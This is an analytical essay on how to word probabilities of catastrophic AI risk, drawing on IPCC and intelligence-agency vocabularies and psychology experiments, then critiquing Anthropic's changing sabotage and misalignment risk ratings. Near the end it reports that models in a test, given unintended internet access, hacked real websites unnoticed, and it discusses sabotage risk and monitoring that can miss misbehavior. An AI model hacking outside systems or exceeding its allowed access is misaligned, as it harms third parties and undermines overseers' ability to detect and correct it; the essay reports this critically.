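The researchers calculated the overlap by dividing the part two ranges share by the whole span they cover together. American intelligence agencies officially define "very unlikely" as 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The measure is strict, because a reader who answers 10–15% scores only 33% even though the whole answer lies inside the official range. An average of 66% is therefore quite good.

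Only 47% of the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. The overlap for those who opened it was 44%, still far below the 66% for people who saw brackets. All the participants had signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more diligent than someone skimming a company's risk report.

Readers can still misinterpret a term after seeing the IPCC's table of definitions, because they have to remember a definition that may conflict with how they normally use the word. In the Illinois experiment, Budescu and colleagues showed the table to everyone in the second group, but only 7.5% of that group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay wholly within the official one, compared with 4.6% of those who never saw the table. Kause and colleagues surveyed climate experts who were writing the IPCC's reports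 and found that they also often misread its terms.

A vaguely described event can also affect how people read a probability word. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-meter rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, but the result is another reason to define an outcome before stating its probability.

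### Where the defined vocabularies came from

Intelligence agencies found that people interpret the same probability words differently long before climate scientists did. Sherman Kent, of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, argued for giving such words fixed meanings in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964). In March 1951, his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a senior State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

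Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five terms, from "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5) to "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Kent also warned readers not to take too much comfort from negative words such as "unlikely". If his office wrote that Fidel Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane, it meant there was about a 25% chance he would try.

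Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision, and others laughed at it. Admirers wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Kent gave up on the idea, partly because writers kept adding synonyms and a complete chart would have exasperated readers. Wark's survey at the time, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

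American intelligence agencies eventually adopted numerical definitions for probability terms. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to use one of two sets of seven terms, in which each term has a defined range. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use, which also has seven ranges. The table shows the term for the same chance in each vocabulary, using the narrowest IPCC term that fits.

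| Chance | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | No term | Remote chance |
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 7% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Falls in a gap between terms |
| 11% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 25% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |

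An American intelligence analyst would call an 11% chance of human extinction "very unlikely". American analysts would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". A developer that says it uses "standard" probability terms therefore has to name the standard it follows.

### Overlapping and separate ranges

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so the IPCC can correctly call a one-in-a-million chance "unlikely", although most people would expect "unlikely" to stop where "very unlikely" starts. The American ranges meet without overlapping, so an American analyst who writes "unlikely" also tells readers that the chance is at least 20%. The British ranges have gaps between them, and 7% falls in one, but this is less of a problem because the boundaries are approximate.

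Separate ranges tell readers more, but overlapping ones suit an author who can only set an upper limit. Someone who is sure that a risk is below 30% but has no idea how far below can honestly use the IPCC's "unlikely", whereas no single American term fits. Budescu still recommends that the IPCC switch to separate ranges, move the boundaries closer to ordinary usage and always put the range next to the word. Authors who know more could then narrow the range, for example from "likely (60–85%)" to "likely (65–75%)". The Illinois volunteers gave narrower answers when shown narrower ranges. How the range is written may also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's readings were drawn less toward the middle by "0–33%" than by "<33%".

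In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used Americans' interpretations of probability words to set numerical ranges that match ordinary usage. They put the boundary between neighboring words where both fitted equally well. In one version of this method, "very unlikely" covers 0–15% and "unlikely" 15–40%. British readers' estimates fell within the new ranges 50% of the time, compared with 27% for the IPCC's ranges. For Australian readers, the figures were 45% and 25%. The new ranges are only slightly wider on average than the IPCC's, so most of the improvement does not come from their width.

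Intelligence analysts also used probability phrases differently from the official definitions. On average, 34 Canadian analysts put "remote chance" at 23% and "very unlikely" at 19%. Among 27 British analysts, the averages were 17% for "remote chance" and 18% for "highly unlikely". The answers varied so much that a few very high ones probably raised the averages. But Ho and colleagues found that the British analysts' readings of most phrases fitted an American vocabulary better than the one British defense intelligence then used.

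Defining probability words to match ordinary usage would make them easier to understand, but too imprecise for AI developers to use for catastrophic risks. If "very unlikely" means anything from 0% to 15%, it covers both a negligible risk of extinction and one that would justify stopping all work. The official vocabularies are not much better at the low end. The American one has no term for chances below 1%, and the British one has a single term for everything up to about 5%. The IPCC's goes lowest, but its bottom term still covers everything up to 1%.

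### The case for bare numbers

In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel review recent research and conclude that speakers who want to be clear about something important should give a precise number, such as 20%, rather than a word. A number can express a very small chance, and others can check it against what happens. People also combine numbers more accurately than words. If a researcher puts the chances of three steps toward extinction at 60%, 40% and 45%, a reader can multiply them, but nobody can reliably multiply "likely" by "fairly unlikely".

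Readers can also misunderstand ranges. Given a range such as 10–30%, some people treat every value in it as equally probable, others assume the middle is the most probable, and some take the upper end as the correct answer. In one study, nearly half of the people who saw a range waited for more information, although waiting was costly and they already had a best estimate.

Adding a word to a precise number can also distort readers' estimates of a risk. The European Medicines Agency recommends describing side effects with both a word and a frequency, such as "common" and "1 in X". People who saw that format gave higher estimates of the risk of side effects from a cancer treatment than people who saw only the number.

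An experiment with about 1,200 people in Canada and the United States tested NATO's intelligence vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants saw the words alone, the words with their numerical ranges, or the ranges alone. Those who saw only the words gave median readings close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Readers understood the probability as well from ranges alone as from words with ranges. About one in nine of those who saw only a word answered exactly 50% and gave no range around it, perhaps because they could not turn the word into a number.

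### Why writers still prefer words

Dhami and Mandel call it a paradox that most people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Words come more easily, and many writers fear that a number will suggest a calculation they never made. Kent's "poets" had the same complaint, and it is partly justified for catastrophic AI risk, as the estimate of 17.42% showed.

Rounding removes much of the false precision, and a rounded figure such as "about 10%" or a range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is still more informative than "low". Dhami and Mandel concede that a range may be the best option when a problem involves several uncertainties and a precise figure would misrepresent them. Catastrophic AI risk is such a problem, so their review supports giving a range more than a single percentage.

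Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers next to its probability words between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because they feared that readers would mistake the figures for scientific measurements. They eventually got used to the practice, and the head of the trial reported that it drew more attention to their judgments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the British government also gives percentages for rare disasters in its national risk register, where it estimates the chance of a reasonable worst-case scenario for each hazard.

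An article in The Cipher Brief defends probability words on practical grounds. The writer argues that much of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale is cumbersome, and that a customer may only need to know that something is likely. That seems right for many everyday decisions. But even this writer adds a number to make a probability word clear, describing analysts as "quite unlikely" to use the official scale "(yes, less than 30 percent of the time)".

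Readers who are bad at mathematics have more trouble with numbers, but Dhami and Mandel report that they have more trouble with probability words too. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, people with better number skills came somewhat closer to the words' official meanings. Some writers avoid numbers out of concern for these readers, but replacing a number with a word may only hide the misunderstanding.

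Numbers can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues point out that people may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much. Hubinger avoided part of this problem by writing ">10%", though he gave no upper limit.

### The proposal to adopt the IPCC's terms

In 2024, a writer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposed that the field adopt standard probability terms in its public writing, with the IPCC's as the default. The IPCC's terms were an obvious choice because climate science, which also makes uncertain forecasts about a controversial subject, already used them and had refined them over some thirty years. The writer thought that most of the public's disagreement came from honest confusion, which clearer language could reduce. The writer preferred numbers in many cases, and wanted the fixed terms for sentences where people would use words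 anyway.

The writer's own main objection was that the scale is too coarse at the extremes. If "virtually certain" covers 99–100%, the scale has no term for 99.9% or 99.99%, and it has the same gap for very small chances. The writer suggested that such cases might call for numbers. But the catastrophic risk from a developer's present models is such a case, so this exception would cover the most important sentences in a risk report.

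The experiments suggest a second objection, which is that most readers still misunderstand the IPCC's terms, even though thirty years of use have made them familiar to scientists. Readers have the most trouble with the extreme phrases, which AI developers would need most. A later review of the proposal addressed much of this problem by recommending that authors put the number or range in parentheses after each term instead of in a separate table. With that change, the proposal is good for moderate probabilities. Without the numbers, the IPCC's words would mainly help readers who already know the definitions.

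### What readers would make of "very low"

None of these experiments used a statement about AI or tested the phrase "very low". Their results about climate and intelligence may not apply to Anthropic's risk reports, because people may read a word differently when the outcome is human extinction. Still, the misreadings appeared in many countries, among experts as well as the public, so they probably occur with statements about AI too.

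The closest phrase to "very low" that researchers have tested is "very unlikely". Readers in the Illinois experiment gave it a median reading of 33%, while the IPCC defines it as at most 10% and American intelligence as 5–20%. If Anthropic privately meant 1 in 10,000, a reader who assumed 10% would overestimate the risk a thousandfold. If it meant 5%, a reader who took "very low" to mean "practically zero" would be dangerously reassured. Neither reader could detect the mistake from the wording. The full phrase, "very low but not negligible", adds a lower limit but doesn't define it.

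Readers may not have learned much from the August change in rating from "very low" to "low" either. In Illinois, the median interpretations of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were identical when the sentences gave no ranges. Someone who read only the new rating could easily have formed the same impression as someone who had read only the old one.

Anthropic rates one danger as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can't tell whether "substantial uncertainty" means that the risk might be high or only that the evidence is limited. Official intelligence standards would not permit this wording without an explanation. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* requires analysts who depart from the PHIA probability yardstick to state and explain what their probability language means. ODNI also bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence,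 because readers confuse the two, and Anthropic's wording comes close to doing that.

A developer could fix much of this by saying that it is rating a probability and putting a range beside the word every time. For example, it might write that the chance of its present models causing a loss of control before the next report is "very low (below 1 in 1,000)", to use an invented figure. The range would stay with the sentence when a journalist quoted it, whereas a table at the front of the report would not. If the staff can't agree on even a rough range, they should say so, as Kent did by using "possible" without a modifier.

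Before publishing, the developer could repeat Kent's test by asking everyone who approved the wording to write down privately the number they think it means. If the answers run from 1 in a million to 5%, the approvers have agreed on a phrase but not on an estimate. The developer could also show the draft to a few hundred members of the public and ask the same question. Wintle and colleagues needed only about 230 people per format to find that numbers in brackets worked far better than a table.

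## Describing a small chance of a very bad outcome

A developer could say that "there is a small chance" of losing control of its next model, or that losing control is "unlikely". Most readers would take the two phrases to mean about the same probability, but the first would make them think about how control might fail, and the second about why it probably won't.

### Phrases that point toward or away from the event

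Psychologists use the term "directionality" for whether a phrase draws attention to reasons an event might happen or reasons it might not. Teigen (2025), the psychologist who chose the term, never thought of it as a discovery, since everyone who speaks a language already knows the difference. Asking people to finish a sentence can show the effect. Someone who reads "There is a small chance that the model will escape our control, because..." will usually add a reason for an escape, such as the model's skill at finding security holes. If the sentence starts with "It is unlikely that", the same person will probably write that engineers are watching the model closely.

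A phrase is positive if it makes people think of reasons the event might happen, and negative if it makes them think of reasons it might not. These labels apply whether or not the event is welcome, so "a high risk of death" is a positive phrase.

A phrase's directionality, meaning whether it draws attention to an outcome happening or not happening, can change the advice people give. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment about a migraine patient considering a controversial new treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" of it helping recommended it. Only a third did so after reading that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, although researchers assumed that both phrases meant a chance of 30% to 35%. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

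Numerical probabilities are less clear than words in leading readers to think of reasons for or against an outcome. People finish "a 30% chance of success, because..." with reasons for success about as often as with reasons against it. When the outcome is undesirable, most of the reasons people give are still for it happening at lower percentages. "A 10% chance of extinction" may therefore lead many readers to think about how extinction could happen.

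### "Unlikely" compared with "a small probability"

The IPCC's terms for probabilities below a third are all negative. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested the effect of this wording in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people.

In the first experiment, 301 British residents gave the percentage they thought a phrase meant and chose a reason why an area would or wouldn't flood. They judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a televised discussion agreed with the other scientists. They also looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and picked an amount that fitted the phrase.

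| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against flooding | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Picked a rise outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 481 people, those who read "unlikely" gave the flood a slightly higher probability than those who read "a small possibility" (24% against 19%). Yet 97% of the people who read "unlikely" chose the reason against flooding, compared with 20% of the others. They can't have chosen it because they thought a flood was less probable.

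Another experiment asked 802 people about an IPCC forecast that the world would warm by 3°C. This time the researchers also tested a plain numerical range and a sentence that stated the forecast in reverse.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 whom readers expected to agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
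| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range worked like the positive phrase. Calling the opposite outcome "likely" to avoid the word "unlikely" does not help, at least when the new sentence contains a "not".

People also tended to think that forecasts with "unlikely" had weaker evidence behind them than forecasts with "a small possibility". The difference was clear when 414 people read newspaper headlines about warming in Australia, but it was too small to be sure of for headlines about declining rainfall in Africa.

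In the experiment on 3°C of warming, concern hardly differed among the four groups, although the researchers had expected the wording to affect it. One participant said that a negative phrase could itself be alarming, because it suggests that someone is denying how serious the problem is. In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". But the effect of the wording on perceived agreement and evidence was strongest when the forecast described warming that people already expected, and weak or absent when the forecast went beyond what they expected.

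This suggests another explanation for some of the results on agreement. A reader who already expects 3°C of warming may doubt that many scientists would endorse a sentence calling it unlikely. A low agreement score would then partly reflect the reader's rejection of the sentence rather than a belief that scientists are divided. If few people expect AI to wipe out humanity, the choice of phrase may affect perceived agreement less for extinction than it did for warming.

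Juanchich and colleagues recommend describing improbable outcomes with positive phrases, such as "a small probability", when the outcomes have good scientific support. An AI developer can't simply follow this advice, because experts disagree about loss of control and there is limited evidence for any particular probability. If the phrase makes readers assume that scientists agree, it could mislead them about AI, even though it corrects a false impression about climate change. The developer would need to state the disagreement separately, whichever phrase it chose.

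### When wording changes a decision

In an earlier study, the same phrases changed what people did. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, had 55 volunteers play landslide experts who decided whether to evacuate an area. Each player made 48 decisions, half after forecasts in the IPCC's terms and half after positively worded versions, such as "a very small probability" in place of "very unlikely". Players earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. If they didn't evacuate, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and none if there wasn't.

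| Result | IPCC's terms | Positive terms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to evacuate before a landslide | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated needlessly | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive phrases but scored higher, because their mistakes lost them fewer points apiece. If the chance of a landslide is *p*, evacuating earns 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average and staying earns −50*p*. Evacuating is better whenever *p* is above 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. The game used chances of 1%, 10%, 33% and 66%, so a player who knew the odds would have evacuated in every case except the 1% one.

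The positive phrases helped because the scoring favored caution. If a needless evacuation had also carried a 50-point penalty, evacuating would have been worthwhile only at probabilities above about 42%, and many of the extra evacuations would have been mistakes. People who disagree about AI often disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Some think that halting a safe model would do little harm compared with releasing a dangerous one, while others worry about the medicines and economic growth that a halt would delay. A company's choice between "unlikely" and "a small chance" may push readers toward one side without giving them a reason. If the company states a number, readers can weigh it against their own view of the harms.

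### Why a worse outcome can sound more probable

People can also read the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome is worse. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported this severity effect in medical forecasts in 1990. The effect was hard to isolate because more serious illnesses also tend to be rarer, and people take that into account too. In three studies published in 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner changed how bad an event would be without changing how common it was, and people still read the phrases as higher probabilities when the event was worse.

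One explanation is tact. Teigen notes that doctors may tell a patient that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that patients often realize this. A reader who suspects a company of softening bad news could likewise assume that a risk it calls "low" is higher than the word suggests. Coxon encouraged this suspicion when he said that executives choose their words "to sound sensible". A reader who thinks that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to promote its products would presumably assume that the risk is lower than the company says.

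### When "unlikely" sounds like "never"

The sea-level task shows an effect that counteracts the severity effect. When people had to name a rise that was "unlikely", about 60% picked one that none of the projections included. Taken literally, the graph showed no chance of such a rise, although the same people said that "unlikely" meant around 20%. They weren't misreading the graph. In the second experiment, the 86% who answered every question about it correctly chose these extreme values as often as everyone else.

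Adding a number after "unlikely" doesn't reliably stop readers from taking the word to mean something that never happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes*, found over four experiments that people still preferred extreme outcomes when a percentage followed the word. This complicates the advice to put a range in brackets after each term, because readers may understand the number and still picture something that never happens. Teigen reports that Jenkins and colleagues recommend giving the number first and the word second, as in "below 1 in 1,000 (very low)". That order takes no extra effort, and Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, found that speakers who use numbers also keep more credibility if the "unlikely" event then happens.

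The effect is limited to certain words. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023), people completed a forecast about battery life or shrinking jeans with a phrase and a value of their own choosing. Most chose values in the middle of the range, and only about 15% chose extreme ones.

Nobody has a graph of past AI catastrophes, so these results don't apply directly to extinction. But the possible harms from AI range roughly from a costly accident to many deaths to human extinction. A reader who hears that "a catastrophe is unlikely" might picture extinction and dismiss the risk, even if the company meant an accident that kills 51 people.

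Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction and calls it "very unlikely". One reader starts from 15%, since people tend to read such words as closer to the middle of the scale, and goes up to 25% because extinction is so terrible. Another takes the phrase to mean zero because nothing like extinction has ever happened. A third also says 15% but, because the phrase is negative, thinks mainly about why extinction won't happen and does nothing. The average of their answers is about 13%, which is far from the first two answers and doesn't show what the third reader will do. Some experiments have found each of these effects, but their relative sizes for human extinction are unknown, so a developer has to test its own wording. It should ask readers to give a number and to complete the sentence "Extinction is very unlikely because ...".

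### Reading numbers below one percent

People may respond differently to a risk stated as 0.1% than to the same risk stated as 1 in 1,000. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, researchers gave people examples of improbable events and had them answer in odds. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

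The examples and the odds format were introduced together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suspected the examples. Another attributed the change to the odds format, since people usually see "one in a million" used for lotteries and percentages used for events such as elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%. Either way, many people evidently have no stable number in mind for the chance of extinction. They can tell that it is improbable, but the number they give depends heavily on how the question is asked.

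People also interpret words such as "low" differently when the chance is small. Teigen mentions Kenneth Calman's 1996 scale for medical risks, which calls anything above 1% high and only chances below 0.01% low. Students and even doctors took "low risk" to mean 5–10%, at least 500 times Calman's limit. The label also affects people who can see the number. In one study, people thought worse of a complication that affected 2 in 1,000 patients when it was labeled a high risk than when it was labeled a low one.

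Familiar quantities can make small chances easier to picture. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Chance of extinction | Roughly as probable as | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 heads in a row | 820 million |
| 1% | 7 heads in a row | 82 million |
| 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 10 heads in a row | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 heads in a row | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 heads in a row | 8,200 |

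Each column distorts something. Ten heads in a row doesn't sound much rarer than seven, although it is eight times as rare. The average number of deaths shows why even a 0.1% chance of extinction could be worth a lot of effort to prevent. But it makes that chance look the same as a disaster that is certain to kill 8 million people, which humanity would recover from.

### Comparisons with aircraft and reactors

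People who warn about AI often ask whether anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so at that rate about 10,000 would crash daily. The comparison makes it obvious that 10% is an enormous risk by engineering standards. Someone given only the number may think of 10% as "probably fine".

But a flight lasts a few hours, while Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" covers ten years. Someone who flies ten times a year takes 100 flights in a decade. If each flight had about a 1 in 950 chance of killing them, their total risk would be 10%. This comparison is fairer and still alarming, since fatal airline accidents happen about once in several million flights. It leaves out that passengers can choose not to fly, whereas an extinction would also kill people who never use AI.

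Nuclear power is another common yardstick, and it is even easier to misuse. American regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Comparing that figure directly with "over 10%" makes AI look at least a thousand times as dangerous, because the benchmark covers only one reactor for one year. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met it would have almost a 10% chance of at least one damaged core within ten years. When the periods and scope match, the two probabilities are about equal, and the difference is in how bad the outcome would be. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged a core but killed nobody at the time.

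Comparing AI risk with the risk of an aircraft or reactor accident makes the AI estimate look better supported than it is, because engineers have long operating records for aircraft and reactors. A speaker who makes this comparison should give both risks over the same period, state which outcome each figure refers to, and say that the AI figure is a judgment.

### Experiments with messages about AI

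*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe throughout.

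Spending an evening on AI risk may change people's estimates more than reading a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so these results are weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

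AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small survey of Americans, is the closest thing to a test of how people respond to stated odds. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and then answered again. In the main round, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The argument that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction was the least effective at raising estimates.

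One reader plausibly suggested that an expert figure of 5% may have reassured many participants, because the median participant had started at 11%. Hubinger's "over 10%" could likewise alarm someone who had assumed 1% and reassure someone who had assumed 30%. But the ranking of the arguments could easily be due to chance, since 500 people were spread over eleven arguments, with only about 45 for each. A dummy argument about AI's contribution to music production ranked third for how compelling people found it. People also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons that included "<1%" than when they used a slider or typed a number.

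In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI risk, drawn from 18 on six themes, and had them choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so a theme can come last even if most people find it fairly persuasive. The researchers also wanted to mobilize the public, whereas a risk report should inform people whether or not the information moves them to act.

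None of these researchers tested how people respond to the same odds of AI catastrophe stated in different words. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares texts that describe AI in human terms with texts that don't. It also includes a separate "Doomsday" group, whose members read about severe risks, to check whether one reading session can shift opinions at all. The best available evidence on how to word the odds of AI catastrophe still comes from studies about floods, landslides and sea levels.

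### Three phrases from Anthropic

That evidence suggests how people might read three of the phrases Anthropic and its staff have used, though only a test could confirm it.

Anthropic rates the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". "Very low" probably draws readers' attention to the chance that sabotage won't happen, as "the likelihood is low" did with a flood for 86% of readers, while "not negligible" reminds them that it could. This combination is sensible, since Teigen recommends phrasing an estimate in more than one way, as in "it is likely, but far from certain". But without a number, a reader who takes "low risk" to mean 5–10%, as the students and doctors did, could read "very low" as 2% and then raise that estimate because of "not negligible".

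Hubinger's "over 10%" draws attention to the reasons extinction might happen. Hohle and Teigen (2017), in *More than 50 percent or less than 70 percent chance*, asked people why a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size, and most gave reasons for melting. When the chance was "under 50%", most gave reasons why the melting would slow. If Hubinger's estimate was 15%, he could truthfully have said "under 20%" and sounded much calmer. Listeners also tend to assume that the true value is close to the stated limit, because a speaker with a much higher figure in mind would have named a higher limit. Many people would therefore hear "over 10%" as 11% or 12%, so if Hubinger meant 30%, he should have said 30%.

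Amodei's "75% chance" of things going "really, really well" leads listeners to think about cured diseases and economic growth, while his "25% chance that things go really, really badly" leads them to think about disaster. He gave both figures, which fits Teigen's advice, but journalists quoted mainly the 25%. An optimist could just as easily quote only the 75%, and listeners who heard only that figure couldn't tell whether the other 25% meant a disappointment or the end of humanity. A speaker who wants to warn people should name the disaster and its probability in one sentence, then give the hopeful figure.

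## Revising a published risk estimate

A series of estimates shows the public how a company responds to evidence, as well as what it thought on each date. Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models will act against its intentions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The rating has moved from "very low, but not completely negligible" to "low". Anthropic changed other things along with the rating, so the move may not reflect rising risk alone.

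### Four ratings in ten months

| Date | Rating | Main models | What Anthropic was rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | Claude Opus 4 | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage that raises the risk of later catastrophes, including through innocent mistakes |
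| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Claude Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions that raise the risk of later serious harm, without honest mistakes |
| August 2026 | "Low" | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, without honest mistakes |

The October rating comes from the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, and Anthropic gave nearly the same rating in February. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, kept "very low" but added the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic still called the risk very low when it later released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

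None of these ratings comes with a probability or a range. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic used "very low" in October to mean that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined. Bowman and colleagues also said they weren't arguing that the risk was below some predetermined level, so readers had no benchmark to compare it with.

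The ratings also differed in which risks they covered. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes by models doing high-stakes work. It excluded them in April and August, which should have lowered the rating a little. In April it also excluded harm through outside customers, because few of them had access to Mythos Preview. It included outside use again in August, which should have raised the rating. The October and February ratings were about contributing to catastrophes, while the April rating was about contributing to "significantly harmful outcomes", a broader category.

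Each change may have been an improvement, but the four ratings are not directly comparable because their definitions differ slightly. When statisticians change how they measure unemployment, they often publish the old and new measures side by side for a while, so people can see how much of a jump comes from the new definition. A developer could do the same by also rating its newest models once under its previous definition.

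### New models or second thoughts

A risk rating can rise because new models are more dangerous or because the company has realized that it misjudged the old ones. Most of the reasons Anthropic gave in April were about the new model, Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than earlier models and worked more autonomously. The jump in capability was also larger than usual, so Anthropic gave less weight to its argument that a new model would probably behave like its predecessors. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released and that the company's monitoring had improved, but it still judged that the overall risk had risen.

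In August, Anthropic attributed its new rating to recent incidents, which also matter for its older models. If a company learns that it can miss serious misbehavior, its earlier ratings were also less secure than they seemed. When it publishes a new rating, it should therefore reassess the old one. Otherwise, people can't tell whether the risk has grown or was always larger than the company thought.

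### A correction after three days

Anthropic also revised the April document itself. It originally wrote that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path" to doing so. On April 10, it narrowed this claim to having an achievable path to "significant improvement" for at least the kinds of alignment failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview.

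In a dated changelog at the front of the document, Anthropic described the change as clarifying that the passage was not about all future alignment risks. Perhaps the company never meant more than that, but only the first version would have led a reader to think that Anthropic knew how to keep the risk low. The changelog lists the altered sections and the reason for the change, but it doesn't quote the old wording, so a reader needs a copy of the earlier file to see how much the company took back.

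A changelog is still far better than an unannounced edit. The April document also has a short section on observations that could change the risk assessment. Few public statements about AI risk include any such observations.

### Was the August change about likelihood or confidence?

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the document that accompanies a model release), Anthropic said it now rated the risk "low rather than very low" because of "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report as saying the company's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty rather than to new evidence.

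But the incidents were new evidence. thezvi points out that Anthropic had run a test in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites. Nobody at the company noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. This weakens an argument that relies on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave, because a lack of detected misbehavior is less reassuring if detection can fail. It doesn't show that any model was trying to bring about a catastrophe.

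IPCC authors in this position would probably have kept the likelihood term and lowered the confidence level. Anthropic changed the likelihood term instead. Similarly, the climate experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues gave different probabilities for a phrase when it was stated with lower confidence.

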